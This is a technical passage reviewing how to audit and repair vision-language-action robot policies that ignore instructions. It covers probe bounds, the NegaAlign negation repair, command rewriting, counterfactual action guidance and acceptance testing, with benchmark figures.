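Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, derived limits on the true share. Let *μ* be the share of errors in which the needed evidence was present but unused. Let *a* be the share in which the probe gives a positive result. If the probe is positive in a share *s* of the errors with evidence and a share *f* of those without, then

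$$a=s\mu+f(1-\mu)$$

Nobody can measure *s* and *f* directly, because nobody knows which errors had the evidence. The researchers therefore alter each failed input in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. One makes the evidence clearer, and the probe is then positive in a share *c* of cases. The other obscures it, and the probe is then negative in a share *h*. They assume that

$$s\ge c\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-f\ge h$$

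The probe detects evidence that is really present at least as often as it detects evidence after clarification. When the evidence is really absent, the probe returns a negative result at least as often as it does after obscuring.

The term $f(1-\mu)$ can't be negative, so $a\ge s\mu\ge c\mu$. For the negative results, the same reasoning gives $1-a\ge(1-f)(1-\mu)\ge h(1-\mu)$. Rearranging both gives

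$$1-\frac{1-a}{h}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{a}{c}$$

Suppose 70% of errors are probe-positive, 90% are positive after clarification and 80% are negative after obscuring. The lower limit is $1-0.30/0.80=62.5\%$ and the upper limit is $0.70/0.90=77.8\%$. If 90% and 80% were the probe's exact rates, the first equation would give 71%.

These limits don't include sampling error. With only 100 failed trials, the 70% could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, which widens the range for *μ* to between 51% and 88%, even if *c* and *h* are exact.

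The assumption can also fail. A probe may predict "yellow" for a banana because bananas are usually yellow, even if the encoder has lost this banana's colour. Obscuring the banana hides that clue too, so the test overstates how often the probe stays negative without evidence of the colour. If the probe stays negative on only 60% of the errors without evidence, the lower limit falls from 62.5% to 50%. Real evidence may also be fainter than clarified evidence. If the probe detects it only 75% of the time, the upper limit rises to 93%.

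Veikherman and colleagues applied the method to two models that answer questions about pictures, using about 6,000 photographs and questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They obscured the object with noise and clarified it by blurring everything around it.

| Model | Estimated share of errors with unused evidence | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

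Blurring the surroundings hardly changed the probe's results on LLaVA, so the upper limit there is too high to be informative. Stronger noise makes the probe negative more often, which raises the lower limit, but it can also destroy the answer. The researchers chose a level at which the object was still recognisable.

Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the diagnosis, although most errors remained in both groups.

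The study covers evidence in pictures, and nobody has tested applying it to instructions. An auditor could make a request clearer by shortening it, and obscure it by adding noise to the input vector for "left", keeping the noise weak enough that the word remains recognisable. Veikherman and colleagues note that relations and counting would need a different kind of probe, because detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't show which one is on the left.

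When a distinction has only two answers, such as "left" and "right", a probe that must choose one is correct half the time even if the embedding contains no information about either. Then *h* can't be much above 50%, and the lower limit in the example drops to 40%. It is better to count a result as positive only when the probe's confidence passes a threshold set on separate data.

The calculation divides errors only between missing and unused evidence, so the auditor should leave out errors that persist with a hand-made signal. Otherwise, most of the counting errors in the invented audit would be classed as unused evidence, because the probe usually finds the number, even though the robot couldn't have delivered the cups even with a hand-made signal.

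## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Each verdict from the audit calls for work on a different part of the system.

| Fault | Repair | Main cost | Side effect to check for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Pass token states instead of a pooled vector | Retraining the reader | A larger, slower reader |
| Encoding | Replace or retrain the encoder | New embeddings and a retrained reader | Loss of another distinction |
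| Encoding | Send the distinction in a separate field | A new interface and matching training data | Wrong entries in the field |
| Readout | Learn a map between embeddings, or apply logic outside the score | Small | Failure on cases the repair doesn't cover |
| Use | Train on scenes where only the words decide | New demonstrations or labels | Worse results on ordinary requests |
| Use | Strengthen the instruction at run time | About 1.6 times the delay | Less precise movement |
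| Skill | Train the skill | More demonstrations | A new use fault |

### When the encoder loses the distinction

If a probe finds the distinction in the token states but not in the pooled vector, the builder can keep the encoder and pass its token states to the policy. A policy built for one vector needs new input layers and retraining to accept several dozen.

If the token states fail too, the builder has to change the encoder and retrain the reader. A new encoder may have different gaps. In the decoder tests by Kamath and colleagues, RoBERTa-CLIP did much better than CLIP ViT-L/14 on "not" but worse on some prompts with "before".

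A *structured field* supplies the missing fact through a separate input, without changing the encoder. In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the robot policy π0.5 to accept a box drawn on the first image from an overhead camera, so the text could be just a verb such as "pick". Across six kinds of real-world task, the robot averaged a 92.5% success rate, 60.1 percentage points higher than a version that received detailed written descriptions.

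Some of these tasks are hard to put into words, such as placing a cup at a bare spot on a table, but others are easy to describe, such as taking the egg in a given row and column of a tray. General vision-language models located the target from such descriptions about 60% to 70% of the time, whereas the text-only policy succeeded about 25% of the time. Those figures are also a reason to let a person draw the box, because if a model draws it from the sentence, the robot may pick up the wrong egg in a third of cases.

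To train the policy to use the boxes, Yu and colleagues had to collect about two hours of demonstrations for each of 12 scenes. They also mixed in text-only examples so that the policy would still obey ordinary commands. *VP-VLA* (2026) also trains its policy to predict the coordinates of such marks, which is meant to keep the policy from ignoring them.

A box can replace "left", "right" or "the red one". Ordinary code can handle some of the other distinctions. It can send "bring one cup" three times, or send two commands in the right order. It can also stop the arm near the knife, as long as something reliably locates the knife.

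### How NegaAlign repairs "not"

The most direct repair for a use fault is to train on data in which the task can't be inferred from the scene alone. *CAST* (2025) creates such data from existing recordings by adding counterfactual labels, which describe other things the robot could have done in the same scene. With distractor objects present, the resulting policy succeeded twice as often as one trained on only the original labels.

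Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe NegaAlign, a less demanding repair for negation, in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*. They test it on NegaBench, a simulated benchmark with ten scenarios. The commands exclude an object, an attribute, a destination, the nearest or biggest item, or several of these at once. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion.

After training on affirmative commands alone, π0.5 succeeded on 92.77% of affirmative commands and 2.60% of negated ones. A robot that chose at random between two objects would do far better than 2.60%, so the policy was probably acting on the excluded noun. The repair works as follows:

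1. The researchers match each negated command with affirmative commands that satisfy it and one that breaks it. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", placing the fries or the hamburger satisfies the command, and placing the chips breaks it.
2. They freeze the whole policy and insert a small network before each of eight middle layers of its vision-language part. The inserted networks have 11.6 million parameters, about 0.3% of the total.
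3. Each inserted network compresses the instruction's token states into 224 numbers for content and 32 for polarity, meaning whether the command is negated. From the content, it predicts the content of a satisfying command. From the polarity, it computes a gate *g* between 0 and 1.
4. The network then changes each instruction token's state $h_t$ by an amount $\Delta h_t$, scaled by the gate:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+g\,\Delta h_t$$

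5. Training uses pictures from existing demonstrations. For each picture, the original policy processes both the satisfying command and the excluded one, which reveals the image patches whose internal values depend most on the choice. Training pushes those patches, under the negated command, towards their values under the satisfying command. It also trains the gate to be near 0 for affirmative commands and near 1 for negated ones.

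This repair doesn't require demonstrations of negated commands, and the part that generates movement doesn't run during training. For π0.5, the repair took 4.6 hours, compared with 179.9 hours for retraining on affirmative and negated demonstrations together.

| Policy and setting | Negated, before | Negated, after | Affirmative, before | Affirmative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 2.60% | 88.45% | 92.77% | 92.51% |
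| π0, simulation | 15.40% | 63.30% | 68.20% | 68.41% |
| GR00T, simulation | 1.05% | 57.75% | 71.09% | 72.89% |
| π0.5, real robot | 12.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 90.8% |

Retraining with negated demonstrations reached 88.60% for π0.5, so NegaAlign nearly matched it. For π0 and GR00T, retraining was 8 and 11 points better.

These results point to a use fault. The movement part stayed frozen, so the robot already had the skills. The inserted networks work from the frozen model's own token states, so those states must already have differed between negated and affirmative commands. Another experiment suggests where the information went unused. When Li and colleagues blocked the image patches from attending to the instruction, the policy's actions no longer distinguished the satisfying command from the excluded one. Blocking the movement part's direct attention to the instruction had little effect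 in the deeper layers. The words therefore act mainly by changing how the model represents the picture. Without the training step that aligns the image patches, success on negated commands was only 21.35%.

The tests don't show that the policy learned what "not" means, because the inserted networks could have learned a separate translation for each sentence. On the real robot, the five negated test commands match the training commands word for word. In simulation, the 13 training relations cover the benchmark's 13 negated tasks, and Li and colleagues report no test with new wording.

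Some simpler shortcuts are less likely. After the repair, the robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when someone asked for it, so it had not learned to avoid knives altogether. In one simulated scene, two commands have opposite exclusions, so one requires the soy sauce on the right plate and the other requires the water on the left plate. The policy succeeded either 98.5% or 99% of the time in this group, with the other figure belonging to the companion dumbbell group. If it had ignored the exclusions, it could have succeeded at most half the time. The real-robot scenes have no such opposite commands. "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" always means the spoon, so a test with "but not the spoon" would be more informative.

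### Rewriting the command with another model

A separate language model can turn "not the knife" into "the spoon" before the policy receives the command. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that received the camera image and the command. The policy, π0.5, then succeeded on 55.70% of negated commands. Its success on affirmative commands fell from 92.77% to 71.58%, because those commands also went through Qwen3-VL-2B.

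Li and colleagues conclude that direct rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting. I think the result reflects the rewriter they used, Qwen, more than rewriting in general. Qwen changed "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate", and left one command about dumbbells unchanged. On commands that excluded an attribute, such as a drink that is not red, rewriting reached 94.0%, about the same as NegaAlign's 94.5%. NegaAlign had also trained on the test relations, while Qwen had no special training. A fairer comparison would use a stronger model, rewrite only the negated commands, and do so once per command instead of before every batch of movements.

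A rewriter also has to choose words that the policy handles well. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". They scored many wordings of some training tasks and had a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another model applied the rules to the instruction once, before the robot moved.

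The rules raised a frozen π0 policy's success by a relative 16% to 27% on 12 tasks that were not used to derive them. General rules can't fix every case. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. The rules also depend on the policy, so a builder has to collect new scores after retraining it.

### Strengthening the instruction at run time

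*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that pair familiar LIBERO layouts with new but feasible instructions. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the request in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it completed the training task instead.

Their repair, *counterfactual action guidance*, compares the action the policy predicts with the instruction, $a_{\text{instr}}$, with the action predicted from the scene alone, $a_{\text{scene}}$. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor *ω*, which works like an image generator's guidance scale:

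$$a=a_{\text{scene}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{instr}}-a_{\text{scene}})$$

Suppose the model would place the cup 10 cm to the right of the plate based on the scene alone, and the word "left" reduces that to 4 cm. Setting *ω* to 1.5 moves the target to 1 cm right of the plate, and setting it to 3 moves it to 8 cm left. A large *ω* also exaggerates differences that have nothing to do with the request. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made movements less accurate, and they used 1.5 for π0.5.

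The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, or from a second policy trained without language.

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched requested object | Completed request | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same policy without the instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Second policy trained without language | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

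Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one, and the best version failed on nearly four in five requests. Guidance also raised the delay per batch of movements from 80 to about 127 or 133 milliseconds. The second policy nearly doubled the memory needed and took about three hours to train on eight H100 processors.

Guidance can't repair an encoding fault, because it adds no information about the request. It also can't supply a missing skill, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

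Their real-robot tests show how much a few demonstrations of a rarer task can help. The training data included 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each rarer task. The table combines results from ten trials of each of four rarer tasks: picking up the left cup, picking up the right cup, putting a cup on a plate and putting a cup in a basket.

| Demonstrations of each rarer task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
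|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, the robot succeeded only on the plate task. It never picked up the left or right cup on request, even with guidance. Two demonstrations per task helped more than guidance alone. Recording new demonstrations is therefore the better first step when builders can do it, and they can add guidance afterwards.

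### What clearer wording can recover

Sometimes the person leaves out information that the policy needs. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked 50 people to write instructions for 15 demonstrated tasks. As tasks went from one step to three or more, the average instruction grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words, and people increasingly used one phrase to describe several steps.

The researchers then varied how 120 simulated tasks were described to π0.5, while keeping the tasks the same.

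| Form of the instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| Describes things by their place or appearance | 35.2% |
| Gives the desired result instead of the action | 33.5% |
| Omits the objects or destinations | 26.9% |
| States only a purpose, such as sorting by colour | 22.8% |

A rewriter that correctly filled in the missing details could recover up to 15 points for the last kind of instruction. It would gain little from replacing "the bin on the left" with a direct name. Even complete instructions failed 62% of the time, so better wording can't fix most of these failures.

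Some of the remaining failures depended on how the robot received the steps. For tasks with several steps, sending fully specified commands one at a time raised the success rate of the policy π0-FAST from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 points. But the simulator reported when each step was finished, and a real robot would need a reliable way to detect this.

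These results matter before anyone pays for skill training, because a failure that looks like a skill fault may disappear with different wording, shorter commands or a familiar arm position. If the failure remains when the policy receives the request intact, the policy needs more demonstrations of the skill. The builder should record at least two tasks from each starting scene so that the new data don't create a use fault.

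### Acceptance checks

The auditor should set the pass marks before the repair, then run the old and repaired systems from the same starting scenes.

The first check uses wording that the people making the repair haven't seen, because a policy can do well on familiar commands and much worse when they are reworded. *VLCP* (2026) reports that the VLA-0 policy scored 94% to 98% on LIBERO's original commands. When the researchers changed "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" to "put the butter in the basket", its success on that task fell sharply. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides progressively harder rewordings, from added small talk to commands that mention other objects only to exclude them. For negation, the test should also include commands that exclude new objects and commands that reverse earlier exclusions.

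After a repair, ordinary requests should work as well as before. With NegaAlign, the real robot's successes on affirmative commands went from 229 to 227 out of 250. That is a drop of 0.8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true loss could be almost 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 87%, an auditor needs about 590 independent trials of each version. The auditor should also look at individual commands. Success on the command to put meat and vegetables on the plates "mixing them together" fell from 24 to 19 out of 25, which may be chance but deserves more trials.

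After a repair, all five distinctions need retesting, including those that passed before. A gate trained to detect "not" might also respond to "before", and a new encoder might handle negation better but no longer distinguish counts. Fang and colleagues found that one plausible repair reduced performance. They trained π0.5 with some instructions randomly removed, a common technique for image generators, and used the resulting model for guidance. In one group of tasks, the robot then touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, down from 39.3%.

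The full audit should be repeated after any later change to the encoder, including compressing it, updating the software that splits text into tokens, or changing the standard text around a request. Jang and colleagues found that one software package replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." Someone using that package to test whether the robot stays still without an instruction would actually be testing how it responds to "Perform the task."

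If a distinction still fails, the system should refuse the request or ask a question. The policy can't be relied on to do this itself. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when an instruction was empty or meaningless. The fine-tuned model stopped completing tasks in those cases, but when a command named an object that wasn't there, it still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials.

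They also tested a gate outside the policy. It compares the first planned movements for the command with those for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the difference is no larger than random variation. The gate worked for five of six policies, but for π0.5 it blocked 22% of valid commands and let through 34% of trials with the instruction "xxx".

A builder could adapt the gate by comparing the planned movements for "left" and "right". If they hardly differ, the robot should ask before moving. The gate can't replace the behaviour test, because the robot might plan different movements but still have the two sides reversed.

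The component that decides when to ask the person for clarification must receive their original words, not the faulty encoder's output. If the encoder is known to fail on "left" and "right", this component can ask the person to click on the intended spot. If the robot still fails to obey "do not touch the knife", it should refuse to start until someone has taken the knife off the table.
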